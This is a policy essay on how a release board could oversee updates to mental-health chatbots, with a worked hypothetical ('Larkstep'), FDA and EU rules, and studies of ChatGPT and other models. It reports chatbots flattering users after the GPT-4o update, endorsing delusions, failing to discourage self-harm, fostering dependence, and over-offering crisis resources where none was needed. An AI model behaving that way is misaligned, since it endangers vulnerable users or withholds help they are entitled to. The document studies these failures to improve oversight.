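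These rules assume that researchers know about each change in advance and that a reviewer can judge its effect by reading it. A reviewer knows roughly what doubling a dose will do, but nobody can tell from reading a new sentence in a chatbot's instructions how the chatbot will answer a suicidal user.

### What can change, and who decides

A chatbot's behaviour can change in at least six ways, and its maker fully controls only some of them.

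| Change | Who decides | Does the maker know? |
|---|---|---|
| New base model | Usually the maker | Yes |
| Further training of the base model | Usually the supplier | Not always |
| Edited instructions | The maker, though the supplier may add its own | Only about its own edits |
| New features, such as memory of past conversations | Usually the maker | Yes |
| Withdrawal of an old model | The supplier | Yes, but perhaps at short notice |
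| Shifts within a long conversation | Nobody | Only if it tests or reads long conversations |

A supplier can alter a model without changing its name. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested two ChatGPT models in the ordinary chat app and through an API, the connection that other companies' software uses. When they retested the same API endpoint two months later, its behaviour had completely reversed. GPT-4o also referred users to outside help 40 times as often in the app as through the API. A chatbot maker therefore can't assume its product will behave like the supplier's app, and a board should test the finished product.

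A maker can reduce the risk by using a dated version of a model, if the supplier offers one, and negotiating a contract that requires notice of changes. A company with fifteen employees may lack the bargaining power to get such a contract. The FDA's briefing paper for its November 2025 meeting notes that base models may not be medical devices, even though suppliers intend them to change rapidly. The FDA may therefore have authority over the maker but not the supplier, which knows more about the change.

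Even when the maker chooses to change the base model, the change can have large effects. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) reports automated tests of two AI therapists with identical instructions, in which the one running on Gemini was significantly safer than the one running on ChatGPT. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), fewer than 5% of replies from GPT-5.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5 to deluded users scored above zero on a measure of confirming delusions. The figure was 41% for Llama-3.3-70B, which anyone can download, and 53% to 61% for three smaller open models.

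A maker that switched to one of those open models to save money could make its chatbot much less safe without changing the chatbot's instructions. But an open model has an advantage for a board, because a maker that runs its own copy decides when that copy changes, and no supplier can withdraw it.

### The update that made ChatGPT too agreeable

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This excessive agreement, which researchers call sycophancy, could be dangerous for someone who is becoming paranoid or manic.

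OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what probably went wrong. In the later stages of training, the model writes replies, several "reward signals" score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

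OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before releasing it:

- **Automated tests** generally gave good results, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.
- **Safety tests** focused mainly on malicious users. They also covered questions about suicide and health.
- **A trial with a small number of users** suggested that people liked the new version.
- **Expert testers** spent time talking to the model, and some felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

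OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' unease and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". It had expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night, it edited the model's instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes the company's first public explanation, which was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

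A release board with the same tests might well have approved the update. The most useful warning came from people who had talked to the model and could not quite say what was wrong, so a board should have clinicians talk to a new version as well as read its scores. OpenAI now says it will treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch and that there is no such thing as a "small" launch. It had expected this update to be minor, which is a problem for any system that gives minor changes faster review.

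The withdrawal also shows why it helps if a maker can act without waiting for permission. OpenAI had kept the old version and could restore it immediately. A board should let a maker restore an earlier version without prior approval and report it afterwards, as researchers do when they remove an immediate hazard.

### Are newer versions safer?

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default in August 2025, then announced in early 2026 that it would withdraw the model. Thousands of users protested that its successors were cold and had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this complaint in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* by running three OpenAI models through 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, panic and self-harm. They repeated each conversation five times, and an automated judge scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

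| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |
| Weighted overall score | 9.07 | 9.14 | 9.20 |

Empathy scores did not differ significantly, so the protesters may have been reacting to something else, such as tone. The newer models were better at noticing danger but more willing to give advice best left to professionals. In a scenario about a child who self-harmed, GPT-4o's crisis detection score was 3.6 in the early messages, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. But in a scenario about panic attacks, GPT-5-mini scored about two points lower than GPT-4o on advice safety.

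The overall scores did not differ significantly either, so a board that set only an overall pass mark could miss both changes. The study is limited because it used only 14 scenarios and compared a full-sized older model with the smallest model of the newer generation.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations from 18 people who reported psychological harm, such as delusional thinking, related to their chatbot use. The researchers cut each conversation off after a user message and had another model write the next reply. An automated judge then checked each reply for 16 kinds of behaviour, including endorsing a delusion and discouraging self-harm.

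Delusional behaviour rose from 32.3% of replies with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to about half with GPT-4o, then fell to 15.6% with GPT-5.4. The share of replies that discouraged harm rose from 13.2% with GPT-4 Turbo to 63.2% with GPT-5.4. These percentages don't apply to ordinary use, because the researchers chose conversations that had gone badly.

Both studies suggest that a board should not approve a newer model without scrutiny or assume that keeping the old one is safer. Replacing GPT-4 Turbo with GPT-5.4 would probably have helped people at risk of self-harm, and a freeze on changes would have delayed that improvement.

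### A chatbot can change without an update

A language model's replies depend on the earlier conversation, so it may respond differently to the same message after weeks of talk. Moore and colleagues tested this by including up to several hundred earlier messages in a model's input. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% with 350 messages added.

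Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *The Slow Drift of Support*, created 50 simulated patients and had them talk to three models for up to 20 turns. They counted a breach when a model, for example, promised that everything would definitely be fine, took on a therapist's role or endorsed self-harm. The first breach came after about nine turns on average when the patient followed a fixed path, and after fewer than five when the patient adapted to the model's replies and pressed on its weak points. The simulated patients deliberately pushed hard, so the study does not show how soon an ordinary user would see a breach, but it does show that a five-turn test can miss many breaches.

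Conversation length does not affect every model in the same way. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) measured how truthfully three models answered as conversations grew longer. Phi-4 became more accurate, while Qwen2.5 became less accurate and more confident when the conversation contained misleading material. A chatbot's maker would therefore have to repeat its long-conversation tests after changing the base model.

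An update can also arrive in the middle of a conversation. The new model then reads months of replies that its predecessor wrote, including any that encouraged a delusion. DelusionEval's method closely resembles this situation, so a board could use it to test updates.

### The FDA's plan for changes

The FDA lets makers of medical devices get some future changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how this works for devices that use AI. The FDA issued the current version in August 2025. The process has six main steps:

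1. The maker lists the changes it plans. The FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. The maker must also explain how often they will happen, whether all users will get them and whether software will make them automatically.
2. It writes a "modification protocol" that covers how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. The protocol fixes the pass marks in advance.
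3. It assesses the plan's benefits and risks, and explains how it will reduce the risks.
4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. It can't approve a plan for a device that it hasn't authorised.
5. Before making a planned change, the maker tests the new version against both the original device and the latest version.
6. If the new version passes, the maker can release it without another application, but it must keep records and update the labelling. If the version fails and the maker can't resolve the problem, it must record the failure and not make the change.

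Comparing each update with the original device prevents a slow decline. If each of five updates raised a chatbot's failure rate by 0.3 percentage points, each might look acceptable beside the previous version, but together they would add 1.5 points.

Changes covered by the plan must also keep the device within its intended use. A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new application. The guidance is not binding, but the law behind it is. If the maker departs from an authorised plan, the FDA can seek to seize the device or get a court order.

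### The EU's test for a substantial modification

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to AI systems it classes as high-risk. These systems need a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the maker did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after release, the act exempts changes to the system and its performance that the maker has already described in its technical documents.

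Suppose Larkstep were a high-risk system under the act. If its maker added a feature for diagnosing depression that wasn't planned in the original assessment, that would be a substantial modification because it would change the intended purpose. Switching to a base model that the maker hadn't planned for might also be one, but only if it affected compliance. The maker would have to test the new model to find out whether the rule applied.

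### Can a plan describe how a language model will change?

The FDA's worked examples include software that assesses skin lesions and software that checks the position of feeding tubes on X-rays. The maker of a skin lesion device can plan to retrain it on more images and require the new version to identify at least as many dangerous lesions as the old one. Experts can often establish the right answer for each image. But a conversation about grief has many acceptable replies, and an update may change the chatbot's replies in ways nobody thought to measure.

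A maker can't describe a base model that doesn't exist yet. A plan to "adopt the supplier's next model" doesn't say what will change, so it is probably too vague for the FDA's current guidance. Venable's *The Mind, the Machine, and the Model Drift* (2025), a law firm's account of the November 2025 meeting, says the FDA has yet to resolve several questions, including how specific such a plan can be. It also reports that the committee warned against letting companies use FDA approval as a shield while their products change in ways the agency never reviewed.

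A plan can be useful even if nobody can predict the new model's replies, because it can specify when the maker will run tests, what the tests will measure and which results will stop a release. But it depends on choosing the right tests. The FDA wants makers to test changes in combination as well as one at a time, which is a sensible safeguard against what happened with GPT-4o. OpenAI did test its combined update, but the tests it required for release did not include one for sycophancy. A board should therefore be able to add a test whenever a new kind of harm emerges, even in the middle of an approval.

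### Larkstep gets a new base model

Larkstep's board could sort changes into three groups.

| Group | Examples | What the maker must do |
|---|---|---|
| Notify | Fixing a broken link; changing a colour | Make the change and mention it in the next monthly report |
| Retest | Editing the instructions; adding memory; changing the base model | Run the standard tests and wait up to five working days for one reviewer to confirm that every result is within the limits |
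| Reapprove | Admitting teenagers; offering diagnosis; ending the crisis handover; releasing a version that failed a retest | Wait for a vote of the full board |

The maker would suggest which group a change belongs to, but the board could move it to another. Any change to the text the model receives should require a retest, however small it looks. As in the faster review that ethics committees use, the reviewer could approve a change or refer it to the board, but could not refuse it alone.

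Four months after Larkstep's release, the supplier of its base model announces that it will withdraw the model in 90 days. Larkstep's maker wants to switch to the successor and keep its own instructions unchanged. It has to find out whether serious failures are more common with the new model, which takes more conversations than most people would expect.

Suppose the old version gives unsafe medical advice in 1% of test conversations, and the board wants to know if the new one does so in 2%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. The usual formula gives the number of conversations needed for each version:

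*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% requirements, *p*₁ is the old failure rate and *p*₂ is the new one. With *p*₁ = 0.01 and *p*₂ = 0.02:

*n* = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.0001 ≈ 2,300

The number rises steeply for smaller differences and rarer failures.

| Rise in the failure rate | Test conversations per version |
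|---|---|
| From 1% to 2% | about 2,300 |
| From 1% to 1.5% | about 7,700 |
| From 0.1% to 0.2% | about 23,500 |

The formula assumes that the conversations are independent. Twenty replies in one conversation therefore don't count as twenty tests, and running one simulated patient a hundred times doesn't show how the chatbot treats a hundred different people. Cheng and colleagues used 50 patient profiles and Keeman and Keeman used 14 scenarios, so the board would need many more of both. Testing both versions would take 4,600 conversations in total, and a clinician who spent ten minutes on each would need about 19 working weeks to read them all. The maker would have to use an automated judge and have clinicians check a sample of the conversations and all those the judge flagged.

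Larkstep's maker tests each version in 2,300 conversations about medical advice and another 2,300 containing veiled references to suicide. The results are mixed in much the same way as Keeman and Keeman's. The new version misses 2% of the references to suicide, down from 4%, but it gives unsafe medical advice in 2% of conversations, up from 1%.

How much each change matters depends on how often the situation arises. If 150 of Larkstep's 3,000 users hint at suicide and 1,500 ask for medical advice, the new version would miss three fewer crises and give 15 more people unsafe advice. That advice could range from suggesting the wrong breathing exercise to telling someone to stop taking lithium, so the clinicians have to read the failures before the board can weigh them. The board asks the maker to edit the instructions so that Larkstep refers users with medication questions to a doctor or pharmacist.

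The edit could affect other behaviour, so the maker runs both sets of tests again. Larkstep still misses about 2% of references to suicide, and unsafe advice falls to 32 conversations out of 2,300, or 1.4%, compared with 23 for the old version. The increase over the old version is not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.2 percentage points to a rise of 1.0 points, so the rate of unsafe advice may have doubled.

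A board should therefore not accept "no significant difference" as proof of safety, especially since a maker could get that result by running too few tests. It should set the largest rise it would tolerate and require the whole confidence interval to fall below it. If Larkstep's maker doubled the number of conversations and found the same rates, the top of the interval would fall to about 0.8 points. The plan should set the rules for a second round of testing in advance, so that the maker can't keep testing until it gets a good result.

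These tests can't show whether the new version still relieves depression. Larkstep's trial used the old base model and found an effect size of only 0.25. While both versions are available, the maker could randomly assign new users to one or the other. With about 250 people in each group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a complete loss of the benefit. But only about 500 people start Larkstep each month, and the course lasts ten weeks, so the old model would be gone before the last of them finished. The board could solve this by making six months' notice a condition of approval. Otherwise, it has to approve the change based on the safety tests and monitor users' PHQ-9 scores afterwards.

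### Monitoring and stopping rules

Larkstep could have an independent panel, like a clinical trial's data and safety monitoring board, with a psychiatrist, a statistician and someone who has used mental health services. The release board would appoint and pay the panel's members, and could suspend the approval.

The panel needs rules that it sets before it sees the results. Otherwise, the company can explain away each bad month, and a frightening case may lead the panel to stop a good product. Larkstep's rules might be:

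- **One extreme event.** If the chatbot encourages suicide, staff on duty must restore the last safe version immediately and report it within 24 hours.
- **Too many missed crises.** If there are nine or more in a month, the company stops admitting users until the panel has investigated.
- **A change in test results.** The company runs 300 new test conversations every day and investigates if failures rise.

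The limit of nine assumes that Larkstep usually misses three crises a month. At that rate, it would reach nine by chance in about one month in 260, which means roughly a 4.5% chance of a false alarm in a year. The limit has to be high because each monthly check is another chance for a false alarm. In a trial, testing the results five times at the usual 5% level raises the chance of at least one false alarm to about 14%.

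However, the rule is slow to detect moderate harm. If the true rate doubled to six missed crises a month, the panel would see nine or more in only about 15% of months. The daily tests help because they reach 2,300 conversations in eight days and could reveal an unannounced change by the supplier before it affected many users.

Stopping a chatbot can also cause harm. Keeman and Keeman cite research on the companion app Replika, whose users felt loss and betrayal after an update abruptly changed how it behaved. Larkstep should normally restore an earlier version instead of shutting down, and tell users what has happened. If the supplier has already withdrawn the earlier model, the maker needs a tested substitute. It could keep a second approved base model ready, but it would then have to run every retest on both models.

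### Can a board keep up?

OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT over the previous year, or about one every ten weeks. In RAND's survey, full review at university ethics committees took an average of 44 days. At that pace, a board would approve each update about a month before the next one arrived. If a supplier released four models in seven weeks, the same board might approve the first only a few days before the fourth appeared.

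Larkstep's maker does not have to adopt every new model, so this comparison overstates the problem for a product like Larkstep. The maker could change the base model twice a year, with a retest and five days of review each time, and go to the full board only if a result fell outside the limits. The board would need to meet about every two weeks to deal with those cases. Larkstep's timetable therefore depends more on how soon suppliers withdraw old models than on how often they release new ones.

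If newer models are better at recognising someone in danger, skipping updates leaves users less well protected. A board could ask makers to run the standard tests on the leading new models every six months, including those they don't intend to use. If one of them missed half as many crises as the approved version, the maker would have to explain why it was not switching.

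## Where does the analogy fail for general-purpose language models?

An ethics committee needs a specific description of what it is reviewing, authority over the study, and a way to compare the study's risks with its benefits. Larkstep's maker could tell its board what the chatbot was for, whom it would admit and which version it would run, but no company could describe a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT that way. The other two needs are also harder to meet with a general-purpose model, although purpose-built chatbots have some of the same problems.

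### Support that nobody planned

An ethics committee approves a protocol with a stated purpose, but people often start using a language model for one purpose and end up using it for another. For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people in the United States who used chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. Most had begun with tasks such as schoolwork or planning and had drifted into talking about their relationships and distress. One could not remember how the change began and noticed it only after a conversation became upsetting. The researchers also tried to recruit people who used purpose-built chatbots, but everyone they recruited used general-purpose ones.

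We can't tell from eighteen volunteers how common this drift is. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, cite company reports that about 3% of interactions with ChatGPT and Claude involve emotional support. They argue that much of this support comes up in passing, such as when someone asks for help with a tense email and starts complaining about the colleague it's for.

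They also describe an experiment, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day for 28 days. Before and after, participants said whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among those who had to talk about personal matters, the preference for humans fell by 10.3% and the preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those who could talk about anything, the changes were 5.4% and 9.5%. The preferences of people who had to avoid personal topics hardly changed. Stated preferences may not match what people later do, but those of the open-ended group shifted even though nobody had asked its members to seek support.

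A board could reply that it only needs to foresee a use, whether or not the maker intends it. Safety agencies crash-test cars even though cars aren't meant to crash. A board could similarly run test conversations in which a user starts by asking for help with homework or an email and later expresses despair.

OpenAI already runs tests of this kind. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in a later, apparently harmless conversation. In tests that spread the signs across several conversations, the summaries and related training improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. OpenAI did not give the starting rate, so a board would have to ask how many responses were still unsafe.

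The reply therefore works for testing, but it does not settle what an approval would cover, because nobody can say exactly when help with an email becomes emotional support. That unclear boundary also makes informed consent harder, since a person who wants an email rewritten has no reason to read a notice about therapy.

### No entry criteria

A study's protocol sets out who may take part, and Larkstep excludes people with psychosis or current suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT's terms exclude only children under 13, so people can use it in any state of mind, and most have no reason to mention their mental health when they sign up.

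The company could respond by using people's behaviour in the product to work out who needs more protection. OpenAI does this for age. According to Fortune (2026), it estimates whether a user is under 18 instead of verifying ages. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates technology for children, tested the system by registering several accounts as 19-year-olds and using them like young teenagers. *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports that the testers sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats over seven days, on subjects such as middle-school homework and locker combinations. Some of their messages gave their age as 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies but never moved an account to the teenage version.

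Seven days may be too short, because OpenAI says it also considers how people use an account over time. But a child who has just said "I'm 13" should not have to wait a week for protections meant for children.

Another question is what a chatbot should do after detecting that an adult is unwell. People excluded from a trial usually return to whatever care they had before. But one participant in Vecchione and colleagues' study could not afford $200 for therapy, or even an online service's reduced rate. If ChatGPT turned this person away, they might have no other help.

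*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (Ni and Yang, 2025) argues that ending an emotional conversation abruptly can cause harm, because the user may feel rejected and become less willing to seek help. Ni and Yang base this on counselling theory and users' accounts and have not measured how often it happens. Still, this possible harm is a good reason for a board to require extra protection for people at risk instead of excluding them. For example, ChatGPT could keep talking, refuse dangerous requests and help the person contact someone.

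### What 0.15% means at this scale

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. In a trial of 200 ordinary users, a committee would expect fewer than one such person a week. ChatGPT is so large that the same share is an enormous number of people. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts its weekly users at more than 900 million, which gives:

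900,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,350,000 people a week

If ChatGPT missed the signs in 1% of these cases, it would miss them in 13,500 people a week. The 1% is an assumption, chosen to show that even a 99% success rate would leave many people undetected at this scale.

The two published figures also have different dates, October 2025 for the 0.15% and February 2026 for the 900 million. By 31 August 2026, ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). If the share had stayed the same, that would mean 1.5 million people a week and 15,000 missed cases. But the share may have changed as OpenAI's models, users and methods of measurement changed.

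These numbers don't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed. Many of the people counted were probably suicidal before they opened it, and some may have felt better afterwards or called a helpline because of it. Some were never in danger but were counted because OpenAI accepts false alarms to find more of the real cases. The weekly figures also can't be added up into a yearly total, since the same person may appear in many weeks. In a missed case, ChatGPT failed to respond properly, but the person may still be safe afterwards.

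Even agreeing on a proper response is hard. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge replies to conversations about suicide, psychosis and emotional dependence, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. In OpenAI's automated tests, its updated GPT-5 model gave the desired response in 91% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI deliberately chose conversations in which the model was likely to fail, so applying the remaining 9% to 1.35 million people would be wrong.

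Larkstep's crisis plan would also be impossible to copy at this scale. Suppose software detects 90% of the 1.35 million people and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. Each week it would flag about 1.2 million people correctly and about 9 million wrongly, so only 12% of its alarms would be right. If a trained person spent 15 minutes on each alarm, OpenAI would need about 73,000 full-time staff.

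Human review becomes impractical well before a product reaches this size. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026) describes an AI coaching tool that the American company Grow Therapy offers people between therapy sessions. After 352,649 conversations, the company concluded that clinicians cannot review every reply, so it has people oversee the system as a whole.

However, ChatGPT's size would help a board measure rare failures. A small maker may need months to follow 30,000 users. If OpenAI gave a new model to one user in a thousand, about 900,000 people would have it, and about 1,350 of them would show signs of suicidal planning each week. A board could require such a gradual release and examine a sample of the conversations before the model reached everyone else. It would still need information from outside the transcripts to learn what happened to people after they closed the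 app.

### Weighing harm against spreadsheets

An ethics committee compares the risks and benefits of one study. A board reviewing ChatGPT would have to weigh harm to people in distress against the benefits of its other uses. If about 3% of interactions involve emotional support, the other 97% include translation, programming and work on spreadsheets. A board that counted these benefits would approve almost anything, because the benefits would nearly always outweigh the harm. If it ignored them, it might take a useful tool away from a billion people to protect a much smaller number.

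The best way for a board to avoid putting a value on a general-purpose model's unrelated benefits, such as help with spreadsheets, is to borrow another of the ethics committee's rules. An IRB must find that researchers have minimised the risks, however large the benefits are. A board could likewise ask whether the company could make the model's replies to distressed users safer without making it unreasonably worse for everyone else.

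Some safeguards seem to inconvenience other users very little. In OpenAI's tests of everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without safety summaries. Other safeguards often appear when they aren't needed. ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in response to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from Common Sense Media, whose experts thought none of the prompts called for one. Teenagers who see such referrals all the time may stop reading them.

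This approach fails if the company cannot or will not make the model safe enough. The board would then have to block the whole product or back down, and a company with a billion users would expect it to back down. The board would need smaller penalties, such as stopping new sign-ups by teenagers.

The board would also have to consider the long-range effects that an IRB sets aside. If Shi and colleagues are right that ordinary use makes people less inclined to confide in one another, each person's loss may be too small to notice, but the combined effect on society could be large.

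### Users and developers can change it

Participants in a drug trial can skip a pill but can't change its formula. People who use language models often do something close to changing the formula, by altering how their chatbot behaves. Many participants in Vecchione and colleagues' study had written instructions telling their chatbot not to flatter them. One had spent months building a romantic companion in ChatGPT. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, he felt that the company had "lobotomized" the companion, and he tried to recreate it on another company's service.

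Other developers can also add personas that change what users get. Jared Moore, a Stanford researcher quoted by the Daily Herald, objected that people could find supposedly "licensed" therapy bots in the ChatGPT store.

A company that releases an open model has even less control over it. Anyone can download the model, train it further, remove its safeguards and offer it under another name, and the company cannot recall the copies. The inability to recall them matters even when nobody has altered them, because the open models in *Lost in Delusion* often confirmed users' delusions.

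A board could deal with much of this by approving services instead of models. OpenAI would need approval for ChatGPT, and anyone who offered a therapist persona to the public would need separate approval for it. The store could refuse to list unapproved personas. The board could also test whether ChatGPT's safeguards still work when a user instructs it to be a devoted partner or never to mention helplines. The safeguards should withstand the instructions that lonely people commonly write, even if they can't stop every trick.

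A board could do little about people who run a model on their own computers, or about websites that operate from other countries. Most people use the large companies' apps, so the board could still cover most of the risk. But strict rules for those apps would make the alternatives more attractive to anyone who disliked the safeguards.

The pace of updates adds to the difficulty, since the version that a user has customised may be gone within months.

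### The maker can say it isn't medical

An IRB has authority over a study because it is research, but the FDA's authority over a chatbot depends on the chatbot's intended use, and OpenAI offers ChatGPT for almost everything. An article in the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) argues that even chatbots made for mental health are not medical devices, because they offer general coping skills and do not claim to treat a specific condition. If that is right, a product presented mainly as an assistant for everyday tasks is not a medical device either.

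Makers can also change their claims quickly. *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda* (Shastri, 2025) reports that the makers of the chatbot Earkick at first avoided calling it a therapist, then adopted the word because users used it and because it would help people find the app in searches. As states began to restrict AI therapy, the company changed "Your empathetic AI counselor" on its website to "chatbot for self care".

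Singh, Vecchione and colleagues argue in *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) that language models regularly function as mental health tools, whatever their developers call them. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) similarly finds no meaningful policy distinction between chatbots sold as companions and those that people use as companions.

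A legislature could therefore give a board authority over any chatbot that many people use for emotional support, regardless of the maker's claims. This is the best answer to the problem of jurisdiction, and Shi and colleagues want regulators to take a similar approach. The law would need a threshold, because people also tell their troubles to search engines and video game characters. It might cover any conversational product that more than a million people use for emotional support each month.

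But only the company would know whether it had crossed that threshold. OpenAI chose to publish its estimates of how many users show signs of distress, but a company might choose not to make such estimates if it expected them to lead to regulation. The law would have to require companies to measure this use and let an outside auditor check the result.

### Would approval push people towards ChatGPT?

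If purpose-built chatbots had to wait for approval while general-purpose models did not, some people might switch to the product that nobody had examined. States that restrict AI therapy are an early test of this, because some purpose-built products have left them while ChatGPT remains available.

The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation (IDFPR), which enforces the state's AI therapy law, said the law would protect patients from "unregulated and unqualified AI products" (*Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois*, 2025). The app Ash responded by blocking users in Illinois. Shastri reports that people who download it there see a message urging them to email their legislators and complaining that the law leaves "unregulated chatbots" free to cause harm. Earkick remained available in Illinois but changed its wording.

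In IGPA's *Q&A with Sara Gerke*, Gerke, a law professor, sees the departure of some apps as a sign that the law is having an effect, but notes that patients can still turn to ChatGPT for similar conversations. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told Marketplace (2025) that such bans do not address people's use of ChatGPT and Character.AI for support.

This evidence shows that the law changed which products people in Illinois could get, but not how many of Ash's former users moved to ChatGPT, found a therapist or gave up. A researcher could find out by surveying people in Illinois and a neighbouring state without a ban, before and after the law took effect, and comparing the changes.

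The Mental Health UK poll found that most people who use chatbots for support already use general-purpose ones, which also limits how many could switch to them. MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health* describes an American survey in which 69% of young people who sought support from chatbots used general-purpose ones.

Making a purpose-built chatbot wait for approval can cause more harm than it prevents only if people switch to a riskier product. Suppose 10,000 people want to use a chatbot that would seriously harm one user in 1,000, and a general-purpose model would seriously harm two in 1,000. The wait prevents ten cases of harm from the chatbot, but it causes ten if half of these people switch to the general-purpose model and 20 if all of them do.

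There is some evidence that purpose-built products handle emergencies better. When Common Sense Media's testers told mental health apps for teenagers about suicidal thoughts or similar dangers, a parent or guardian received a phone call within 15 minutes. In a comparable test, ChatGPT sent no alert within an hour. But those apps may be better than average, and ChatGPT could easily be safer than a wellness app whose maker discloses nothing about how it works.

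Nicholas Jacobson, who led the Therabot research, told Shastri that Illinois gave developers no clear way to show that an app was safe and effective. A release board would at least provide one. It could limit displacement further by letting a small number of people use promising products early, as Larkstep's board did. But if a release board had no power over general-purpose models, it would be strictest with the companies that had tried hardest to build something suitable.

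### Could a board approve a mode instead?

A board could avoid many of these problems by approving one part of a general-purpose product instead of the whole model. It might approve a support mode with its own instructions, safeguards and tests, without reviewing the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI has built something similar for young people. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (18 August 2026), it promises stronger protections for users aged 13 to 17, including parental alerts about certain dangers. Its rules for this group say ChatGPT should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Allison Mishkin, OpenAI's head of child development, told Fortune that her team had looked for cues that might lead a teenager to form a relationship with the model.

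ChatGPT for Teens has much of what a board would need, including a defined group of users and a published standard of behaviour. It is a set of instructions, detection software and other features that OpenAI switches on for people it knows or believes to be teenagers, rather than a separate app or model. Writing for Common Sense Media in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky call separate experiences for minors the right direction in principle. Common Sense Media then tested whether ChatGPT for Teens worked.

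Its researchers had already tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts from 13 July to 17 August, and they repeated the same prompts after the launch, from 25 August to 28 September. They sent more than 4,000 prompts in all. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 different mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a helpline. The table shows how ChatGPT responded to those 201 on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

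| Share of replies that | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Offered a hotline, a professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |
| Asked at least one question | almost all | 13% |

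Common Sense Media wanted at least 95% of replies to offer some resource, and ChatGPT fell well short both times. The drop from 77% to 74% is only about six prompts and could be chance, since a model may answer the same prompt differently on another day. The drop in questions ChatGPT asked is much larger. Many of the earlier questions were safety checks, such as whether the teenager felt faint or had chest pain.

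The clinicians also judged much of the new mode's advice sound. It consistently refused explicit sexual roleplay and generally did not provide methods of self-harm. The share of replies that named a hotline rose from 4% to 58% on substance use but fell from 63% to 3% on depression.

To test the parental alerts, the researchers linked more than a dozen new teenage accounts to parents' accounts. Testers played four teenagers in crisis for five minutes to an hour. One asked for a plan to end her life. None of these tests triggered an alert. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, but some of the test accounts had been linked for longer. Two alerts did arrive after the launch for another account, which testers had used for weeks, both within an hour of the relevant test.

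ChatGPT's replies to the 168 prompts about relationships and growing up were mostly the same as before. When a tester said that their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it still replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." In *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026), Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said that the new version did not behave very differently from the old one and that parents would have no way of knowing.

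The researchers can't be sure that the new mode caused the differences, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September. They also did not calculate how often their raters agreed. They used ChatGPT's default style, but teenagers can make it warmer and more enthusiastic, which may affect emotional dependence.

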